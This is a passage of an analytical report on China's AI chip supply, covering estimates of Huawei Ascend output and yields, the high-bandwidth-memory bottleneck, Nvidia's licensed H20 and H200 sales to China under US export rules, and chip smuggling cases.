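Nobody outside the companies has published a measured yield. The 40% that industry insiders gave Hindustan Times is an average for advanced chips, but yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, then at the same defect rate about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies do, and about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC. The Ascend 950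 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei cut each die to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve the yield.

Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking one logic die on another, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its 2026 phone processor, which folds part of the circuit into two layers, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Large dies are much harder to stack. At the defect rate above, both dies in a stack work about half the time if they are phone-sized, but only 1% to 2% of the time if each measures 800 square millimetres. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030. Epoch AI notes that US rules do not cover most of the tools that bond the dies together, so this route is more open to China than EUV.

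### Estimates of Ascend output

Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | US government assessment | At most 200,000 AI chips | None |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Model of die stocks, yields and HBM | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans | About 300,000 of the 910C | About 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
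| Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of each source of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The second row comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The Bloomberg figures appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025).

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Kessler may have meant only what Huawei could make with Chinese dies. Epoch AI and Patel et al. count every finished Ascend processor, including those with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Bloomberg counts dies, and its 1.6 million would make only 800,000 two-die processors.

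Huawei's claims support the higher figures. In September 2026 it announced that customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is the standard 384-processor system, they contain more than 384,000 910C processors alone. Some of those may date from 2026, and nobody has checked Huawei's count.

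Epoch AI's total for 2026 consists of three products:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which in Epoch AI's view uses ordinary memory instead of HBM;
- 430,000 of the 910C, using Korean HBM that Huawei bought earlier or that smugglers brought in;
- 320,000 of the Ascend 950DT, 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

The total is uncertain because the 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei plan, not a count of finished chips, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling estimate highly speculative. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million, but the two are not independent because that report also describes what Huawei expects to ship. Huawei has conceded that supply can't keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

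Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer processors in 2026 than in 2025 because its foreign HBM was running out. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 processors with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. If Epoch AI is right, they were wrong about the total because Huawei designed a processor around memory it could get.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

To make HBM, a factory etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper, grinds the die thin and stacks eight or twelve of them. One bad layer or joint can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 95% of the time, about 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks work.

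Until December 2024 Chinese companies could import the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) their AI chips needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then added HBM to export control entry 3A090, as paragraph c, explaining that Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to make such chips itself. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM2E stack, the type in many Huawei 910C chips, delivers about 460 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 4.2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, though Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. BIS limited density instead of bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using a larger number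 of smaller stacks.

BIS presumes it will deny licenses to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese buyers. An exception lets American and allied companies send HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter to packaging plants in China owned by such companies, provided they track what comes back.

BIS announced the control on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks of this memory in all, 7 million of them between those dates. Including stacks from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and calculates that by the start of 2026 Huawei had enough left for about 280,000 more 910Cs. The four-week delay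 in enforcing the rule therefore let Huawei obtain the memory for a large part of its 2025 production.

Patel and colleagues reported that two suppliers had exploited the rule's exemption for HBM already packaged with a processor. The suppliers shipped non-functional chips with HBM attached so that the buyer could recover the memory.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It is very profitable and technically strong in ordinary memory, but according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT has sent Chinese chip designers samples of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's B300, and planned limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the older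 HBM3. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but production has not been confirmed.

High profits on ordinary DRAM may slow CXMT's progress on HBM, since CXMT can't sell a wafer it uses for HBM, at a 25% yield, as server memory at a gross margin above 80%. The export controls make HBM scarce but don't make it CXMT's most profitable product, though Beijing can push the company to accept the lost profit.

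China's requests in trade talks and Huawei's chip designs suggest that memory is the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Huawei also split the 950 into two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR, whose memory is half as fast as the 910C's, is for reading a user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory and is for writing the answer.

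The third piece of evidence is rising prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report, says Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20% to 50% in two months as HBM grew more expensive. Huawei raised its list price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. This evidence is weaker because strong demand would also raise prices, and the price of the 950PR rose by about a third although it may contain no HBM.

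Huawei has said since September 2025 that the chip has HBM of its own design, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) reported. Epoch AI disputes this, citing a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, Huawei has a source of several hundred thousand sets of HBM that no outsider has identified.

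### From wafers to finished processors

A rough calculation for the 950DT in 2026 shows how far apart the two limits are.

1. **Wafers.** Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Suppose a third of that, 20,000 a month or 240,000 a year, goes to the 950DT.
2. **Dies per wafer.** A 30-centimetre wafer holds about 143 whole dies of 400 square millimetres.
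3. **Yield.** At 35%, about 50 of these work, which gives 12 million good dies a year.
4. **Dies per package.** Each processor needs two, so there are enough for 6 million. If 80% survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, that leaves 4.8 million.
5. **Memory.** Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. If Huawei gets 75% of them, again Epoch AI's assumption, it has 1.5 million. At four stacks a processor and the same packaging losses, these are enough for 300,000.

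SMIC could therefore make enough dies for 16 times as many processors as CXMT could supply with memory. Doubling SMIC's yield would provide dies for 9.6 million processors but would not increase output. Doubling the HBM supply would raise output to 600,000. Logic dies would limit output only if SMIC gave the 950DT fewer than about 1,250 wafers a month, or if its yield were near 2%.

The result holds even if the inputs are far off. With the 910C's bigger dies and 18% yield, the same wafers would make about 1.4 million processors, but the same memory, at eight stacks each, would be enough for only 150,000. The HBM supply is the most doubtful input. If CXMT is still in early production, 2 million stacks is too high for 2026, and the gap is wider.

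SMIC has other customers. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, including older nodes, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and needs HBM as well as SMIC's wafers. Even so, on the figures above, a million 950s of either version would use less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

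Memory should become a smaller handicap for China over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. By 2028, Huawei's main handicap will be the computing performance of its chips, which depends more on lithography than on the export control on HBM.

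### Ascend against Nvidia

The comparison below uses TPP, the measure in BIS's rules, and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | First year of volume sales | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,480 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8,000 |
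| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 22,000 |

The B300's score is based on Epoch AI's rating, which is slightly lower than the one Del Sozzo and colleagues used. By TPP, the Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces, because it has much less silicon. Its arithmetic speed is about half the H100's, and Rubin's is 17.5 times the 950's. The 950DT compares better on memory bandwidth, with more than the H100 and half as much as the B300.

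Huawei says each new generation will double computing power. It has moved up the launch of the Ascend 960DT to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Doubling would give that chip a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, about the same as the H100's, more than four years after Nvidia began selling the H100. SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the later gains must come from putting more silicon in each package.

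Huawei's chips perform somewhat worse in practice than their specifications suggest. The 910C's TPP is 79% of the H100's, but TrendForce (2025) cites a report that it achieves about 60% of the H100's performance. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, up to 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Not every pair of chips in the Huawei system can communicate at full speed, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system performs.

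Epoch AI converts each processor into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by the H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's output is 5% to 6% of Nvidia's.

If only processors with Chinese HBM are counted (240,000 of the 950DT), the share falls to about 0.5% in 2026. Including the 950PR, whose memory probably also comes from a Chinese factory, raises it to about 2%. China can therefore make between 120,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents for itself in 2026, depending mainly on where the 950PR's components come from.

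### Home-made lithography machines

SMIC's process still depends on ASML's machines. Chinese substitutes are at very different stages of development, with immersion DUV the furthest along. In July 2026 a Chinese manufacturer began producing immersion machines for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026), *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. If China has been importing about 60 immersion machines a year, the planned output of five would replace about one in twelve. Nobody has published how accurate or reliable the Chinese machines are.

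China's EUV lithography is still at the demonstration stage. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype Reuters described in December 2025 had made no chips by August 2026. In the autumn, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair but did not switch it on. The company claims more than 15 watts of power, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, but outsiders cannot verify these claims.

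ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. At Langdao Silex's 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao Silex seems to have measured the light where the plasma emits it, while ASML measures what is left after the collecting mirror. Langdao Silex expects to need three to five years to bring its source to market. A complete machine would also need mirrors, a vacuum system and a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) concludes that China is still far behind.

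Chinese toolmakers are advancing faster in other kinds of equipment. Soha reports that Bernstein expects their share of China's equipment market to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028. That share includes tools for every step of chipmaking and for older chips, so a factory can buy half its equipment from Chinese suppliers and still be unable to replace the machine that limits what it can make.

### Self-reliance or successful denial

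Chinese state media treat these figures as proof that the controls failed. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), industry observers call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* adds that growing demand gives Chinese chipmakers profits to spend on research. Rising output partly supports these claims. Ascend production went from 507,000 in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025, and may have nearly doubled in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Customers that large give Huawei a reason to improve its software as well as its chips.

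These numbers are all compatible with the case for denial, since most of the growth before 2026 used dies and memory that China bought abroad, and Nvidia's output in H100-equivalents is still about 25 times Huawei's. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That seems high, because the calculation above implies about 4.2 million from all of SMIC's advanced capacity, or 1.4 million from a third of it. But even 1.4 million would be several times what Chinese HBM allows.

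Growth in Ascend output is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make for itself, because it includes chips made with foreign parts from stockpiles that are running out. A better measure is the yearly output of processors with both Chinese dies and Chinese HBM, in H100-equivalents, as a share of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI projects a share of about 1% for 2028, with China making roughly 1 million and Nvidia nearly 100 million. In its optimistic case for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. If the share stays near 1% as the foreign stockpiles run out, the controls are still working. A share of several per cent by 2028 would mean that Epoch AI has badly underestimated Chinese memory makers.

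A rising share would not show that the controls caused the rise. One way to test that is to compare CXMT's progress in HBM, which China can't legally import, with its progress in ordinary DRAM, which China can. If CXMT catches up with SK Hynix faster in HBM than it did in ordinary DRAM, the ban has probably sped it up, although the worldwide shortage of HBM would have encouraged it anyway. CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and now publishes quarterly accounts, but its prospectus mentions no HBM project. Until it reports HBM sales, the best evidence will come from laboratories that take apart a 950DT and identify who made the memory.

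## Whether selling China older chips keeps it dependent

Chinese factories make too little HBM for the processors that SMIC could supply, so American chips that come with memory attached are very valuable to Chinese developers. Supporters of conditional sales expected this need to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's hardware and software. The Trump administration tried such sales twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the much more powerful H200 in 2026, but Beijing discouraged or limited purchases both times.

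### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the October 2023 limits and sold it in China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Customers outside China had little interest in the H20 because they could buy an H100 or something newer.

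In July the government agreed to license the chip after all. Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and AMD would in return pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Nvidia disclosed later that month that the government had issued no regulation to implement the arrangement, which was legally doubtful because the constitution bans export taxes. The licences came too late for the quarter that ended in July, when Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, put H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. That is little more than 1% of its H20 sales in a single quarter before the ban, and a 15% share would be about $9 million.

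In August 2025, Chinese officials were pressing companies, particularly those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025). The officials questioned whether the chips were a security risk, after Americans had discussed building back doors and kill switches into Nvidia's products. A feature that lets Washington enforce the terms of a sale after delivery therefore also gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chip.

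H20 sales are weak evidence about dependence because Washington had interrupted the supply first. A Chinese company that suddenly lost its supplier in April had reason to order from Huawei as insurance, whatever its own government wanted. The interruption and the Chinese government's preferences both reduce H20 orders, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

### The January 2026 rule

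Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's push for its own chips, while withholding the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would preserve the American lead.

BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved licence applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 also qualifies, at 15,832 and 4,800. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 far exceeds both limits, and even a version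 with one die instead of two would exceed the TPP limit.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A company therefore cannot design a new product for this route, as Nvidia did with the H20 for an earlier one. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what else an exporter must certify:

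- **Supply.** American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and the manufacturer will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Use.** No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips, including by remote access.
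- **Buyer checks.** The Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, and the exporter will describe the physical security of the site. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also name any intended remote users in countries of concern.
- **Testing.** Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States will confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese owners and no financial tie to the exporter or the end user.

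The volume cap depends on past American sales of the same product. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it can ship 500,000 to China. Once those customers move to Blackwell and Rubin, their H200 purchases hardly grow and the cap stops rising. BIS thus avoided the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, at least until it approves another product.

The supply condition is harder to check. The H200 and the Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes, so making an H200 for Alibaba may use a wafer that could have gone toward chips for an American buyer. Nvidia has to certify that this will not happen, even though its American customers want more chips than it can make.

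Only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review. BIS still presumes denial if the buyer is elsewhere but has a Chinese parent, so Alibaba can apply for H200s in Hangzhou under the new policy but its Singapore subsidiary cannot. The restriction prevents Chinese companies from spreading approved chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it also keeps the chips out of places like Singapore, where American officials would probably find data centres easier to inspect.

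### Why chips from Taiwan pass through America

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Shipping the chips directly from there to China would be a re-export, which BIS still reviews with a presumption of denial. The laboratory must also test them in the United States. The chips therefore go to the United States for testing and then to China.

The detour through the United States lets the government collect a tariff. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips with the same performance limits under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. According to Morgan Lewis, he linked the tariff to his promise to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies, among others, are exempt,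 so in practice the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

The H200 tariff is legally tidier than the H20 revenue share because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but lets the government tax imports, and H200s bound for China are now imported into the United States before being exported. A court might still look at the tariff's purpose rather than its form.

The 25 percent tariff modestly undermines the reasons for selling the chips. On an H200 with a hypothetical import value of $25,000, the duty is $6,250. Nvidia can pass this on to buyers, which makes the H200 more expensive relative to Huawei's Ascend, or absorb it, which leaves the company less to spend on research. Neither effect has mattered much so far, because Chinese companies have wanted more H200s than they could get.

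### What reached China

In February 2026, Washington granted Nvidia its first licence to sell H200 chips to China, for small amounts to specific customers. In its annual report that month, Nvidia recorded no revenue from the licensing programme and warned that China might not allow imports. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). The buyers BIS cleared included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

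In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries followed in August. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from early November, cites one source saying several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Two other people said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import.

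On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, told analysts that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H200, for which Nvidia gave no separate figure. Kress then said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

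The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Server prices allow a rough estimate of how many chips it represents. CNA reported that an eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was therefore about $300,000 a server, or $37,500 a card including a share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 H200s. At the $20,000 that Amodei assumed for Hopper chips, it would buy 120,000. Either number is consistent with several large buyers each getting about 10,000.

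It is inconsistent with Nvidia having sold the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong to licensed buyers by October, because those chips would have cost between $12 billion and $22 billion. Some may still belong to Nvidia or a distributor. Others may have come through sales that Nvidia recorded in another country, which would put them outside the licensing programme. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so shipping a chip to a warehouse there already required an American licence.

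### Why Nvidia stopped

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had no reason to send more chips while stock equal to several times the past quarter's sales was waiting at the border in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also blames Beijing, saying China had largely refused the H200 before Nvidia stopped selling it, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*.

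US policy may also have been a factor. BIS published its rule on rented computing just before the announcement, and on the day of the announcement Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The company could also afford to give up the business. TNW (2026) argued in August that Nvidia could lose a market the size of China and still grow, and the quarter's revenue, double that of a year earlier, supports this.

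Nvidia had left China out of its forecasts in May and August and then sold $2.4 billion there, so leaving China out again in November would mean little by itself. Kress's statement that shipments had ended is stronger evidence.

Trump has since suggested a different sale that follows Lutnick's formula. In a Fox News interview the week of the announcement, he said the United States might allow China to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's account of his meeting with Xi that week did not mention chips. Democrats won both chambers of Congress earlier that month, which will make it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises Beijing.

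### Did China buy?

The clearest sign that Chinese companies wanted the chips is that the price of H200 servers tripled. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter.

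If those cards arrive, they may do more to keep China on Nvidia's platform than the H200 did. A data-centre chip can have a TPP of up to about 2,400 without falling under 3A090. For illustration, 3 million chips at that limit would have the combined TPP of about 450,000 H100s, more than twice what Beijing's reported ceiling on H200s would allow. The cards also run CUDA. But the orders may not be delivered, and Beijing could stop these imports as well.

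The Chinese government accepted only what it thought it needed. It let companies use H200s to train models but wanted them to give Chinese processors priority for inference. Huawei's hardware and software are weakest at training on thousands of chips, while inference is a larger market and an easier one for a new supplier to enter. Tom's Hardware reported that in December 2025 Chinese regulators had also considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Huawei's Ascends or processors from its rival Cambricon. H200 sales would then add to Huawei's orders instead of reducing them.

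The first premise of the case for sales therefore failed for the most important buyer. Sacks had said a few days after the H200 decision that China was rejecting American chips, so the administration knew of the problem before it wrote the rule. Supporters can fairly point out that Beijing's refusal hurt China's best companies, which went without hundreds of thousands of chips sitting in a warehouse near the mainland while prices on the unofficial market tripled.

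### Did the sales slow Huawei?

Nothing suggests that H200 sales to China reduced Huawei's chip sales. Huawei could not meet demand and raised its prices during the year, so it had other customers for any chips that H200 buyers did not order.

Selling H200s in 2026 therefore mostly added to China's computing power. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 64,000 to 120,000 H200s equal 7% to 14% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would add another 68%, and Beijing could let them in at any time.

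The H20 offers a better comparison because Nvidia sold it in large quantities. In 2024 and early 2025, Chinese companies could order as many as Nvidia could supply. Huawei still made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had roughly halved by May 2025. But the controls had already forced Nvidia to sell China weakened chips, so supporters of sales can say Nvidia lost share because of this rather than because of competition from Huawei. Huawei's 2024 output also depended on dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it, a source that the foundry rule has since closed.

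The argument that chip sales keep China dependent is strongest for software. Because Beijing reserved the H200 for training, China's leading developers kept using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, for their most demanding work, where switching platforms is hardest. But according to UA.News, leading Chinese laboratories had also found ways to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips outside China. This also kept them on CUDA, so sales to China may have contributed little even to their software dependence.

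### Did the conditions hold?

No public evidence shows that a licensed H200 went to a forbidden user, but the programme delivered few chips and lasted only a few months. The laboratory tests could confirm what a chip was before it left the United States, but not what happened to it afterwards. BIS relied on the Chinese buyer to check its own customers, and American officials could inspect a data centre in China only if Beijing agreed. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a customer's promise will not protect them if other facts point to a violation. That rule puts the risk on Nvidia, which cannot easily check what happens in Alibaba's data centres.

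The high price of H200 servers gave licensed buyers a reason to break the conditions by reselling their chips. At $900,000 for eight cards, each card was worth about $112,000, several times what a licensed buyer would have paid. A buyer that resold its chips would lose access to future ones, but that threat is weaker when future access is uncertain, and it became much weaker on 17 November. BIS could test compliance by asking each buyer to account for its cards by serial number, starting with the buyers who received about 10,000.

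Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had also reached China outside the programme, through intermediaries and indirect routes. Dealers on the mainland were also offering servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington has never licensed for China, for more than 20 million yuan each. This unofficial trade grew more profitable as Beijing restricted licensed imports.

The volume cap may have mattered least of the conditions. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong came through the licensing programme, Nvidia would have had to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers to stay within the cap. BIS has not published the number shipped to American customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cap would ever have limited sales.

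### Too late or too small

Supporters of conditional sales can answer that nobody has yet tried the policy. By December 2025 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was, in Huang's words, already zero. Beijing had spent the summer telling companies to buy from Huawei, and those companies had watched Washington, within four months, ban the H20, allow it again and demand a share of the revenue. Developers choose platforms years ahead, so an offer that might end with the next summit could not change many decisions. On this view, the United States should have sold good chips steadily from 2022, when Chinese companies still preferred them and Huawei had little to sell.

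The offer came late. Chinese buyers could not tell in January 2026 whether the H200 would still be available in a year, and the November halt showed they were right to doubt it. A steady policy might have kept more of them on CUDA, and the record since 2025 does not rule that out.

The complaint that the sales were too small is weaker. Washington licensed more chips than Beijing would let in, so China set the limit, and it was building its own industry regardless, as Amodei had predicted. Larger American quotas would not have helped, because the policy works only if Beijing cooperates with an attempt to keep Chinese companies dependent.

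Pottinger's warning about China's military also remains untested, because roughly 100,000 chips spread across the internet companies are too few to show what large sales would have done.

The 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong warehouse could settle part of the argument. If Beijing lets them in and Huawei's customers cut their orders or Huawei lowers its prices, that would be the first direct evidence that American sales can take business from Huawei. If Huawei still sells everything it makes, the chips will only have added to China's supply of computing power. The result depends largely on when Beijing lets them in. While Huawei is short of HBM, it will almost certainly sell everything it makes, and by the time Chinese factories can make enough memory, the H200 will be too old to compete for many of Huawei's customers.

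## Whether smuggling and rented computing undo the controls

Chinese companies got perhaps 100,000 H200s through licensed sales in 2026, but they have other ways to use American chips. Smugglers carry chips into China, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy them, and data centres outside China rent out time on them. Smuggling has been illegal since the October 2022 rule, and subsidiaries have needed a licence since October 2023. Renting was lawful in most cases until November 2026, which made it the safest choice for a large company with a reputation to protect.

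### Smuggled chips

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Its researchers inferred the total from press reports of deals and from resellers' offers, so their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At Amodei's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth $2.8 billion, which is between the $1 billion he thought a buyer could hide and the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide.

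The middle estimate of smuggled chips is large compared with China's own production. Huawei made about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s if nearly all were the single-die 910B, which has half the TPP of a 910C. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s, smugglers supplied 70% as much computing power as Huawei that year at the middle estimate and 5% at the low end of the range.

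The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20. The report relied on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade. It put the price of a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, at up to $489,000. If buyers spent the $1 billion on these servers at that price, they got about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 37,000 H100s.

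By November 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, about six times the 2025 price, though the two prices may be for different models. The rise suggests that smugglers have not kept up with demand, but it doesn't show how many chips they delivered.

Prosecutors have described individual networks in more detail:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia.
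- In August 2025 US prosecutors in California charged two people with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included about 400 of Nvidia's A100s.
- In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.
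- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, which they did not charge. They allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

In the American cases, prosecutors say roughly $700 million of chips went, or nearly went, to China over almost three years. That is a quarter of what the think tank's middle estimate implies for 2024 alone. Either most smuggling escapes prosecution or the estimate is too high, and the cases aren't enough to tell which.

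### Chips bought by foreign subsidiaries

The October 2023 headquarters condition covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are. Doubts about the condition arose after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, because that rule had restated parts of the older controls. BIS resolved those doubts in its May 2026 guidance.

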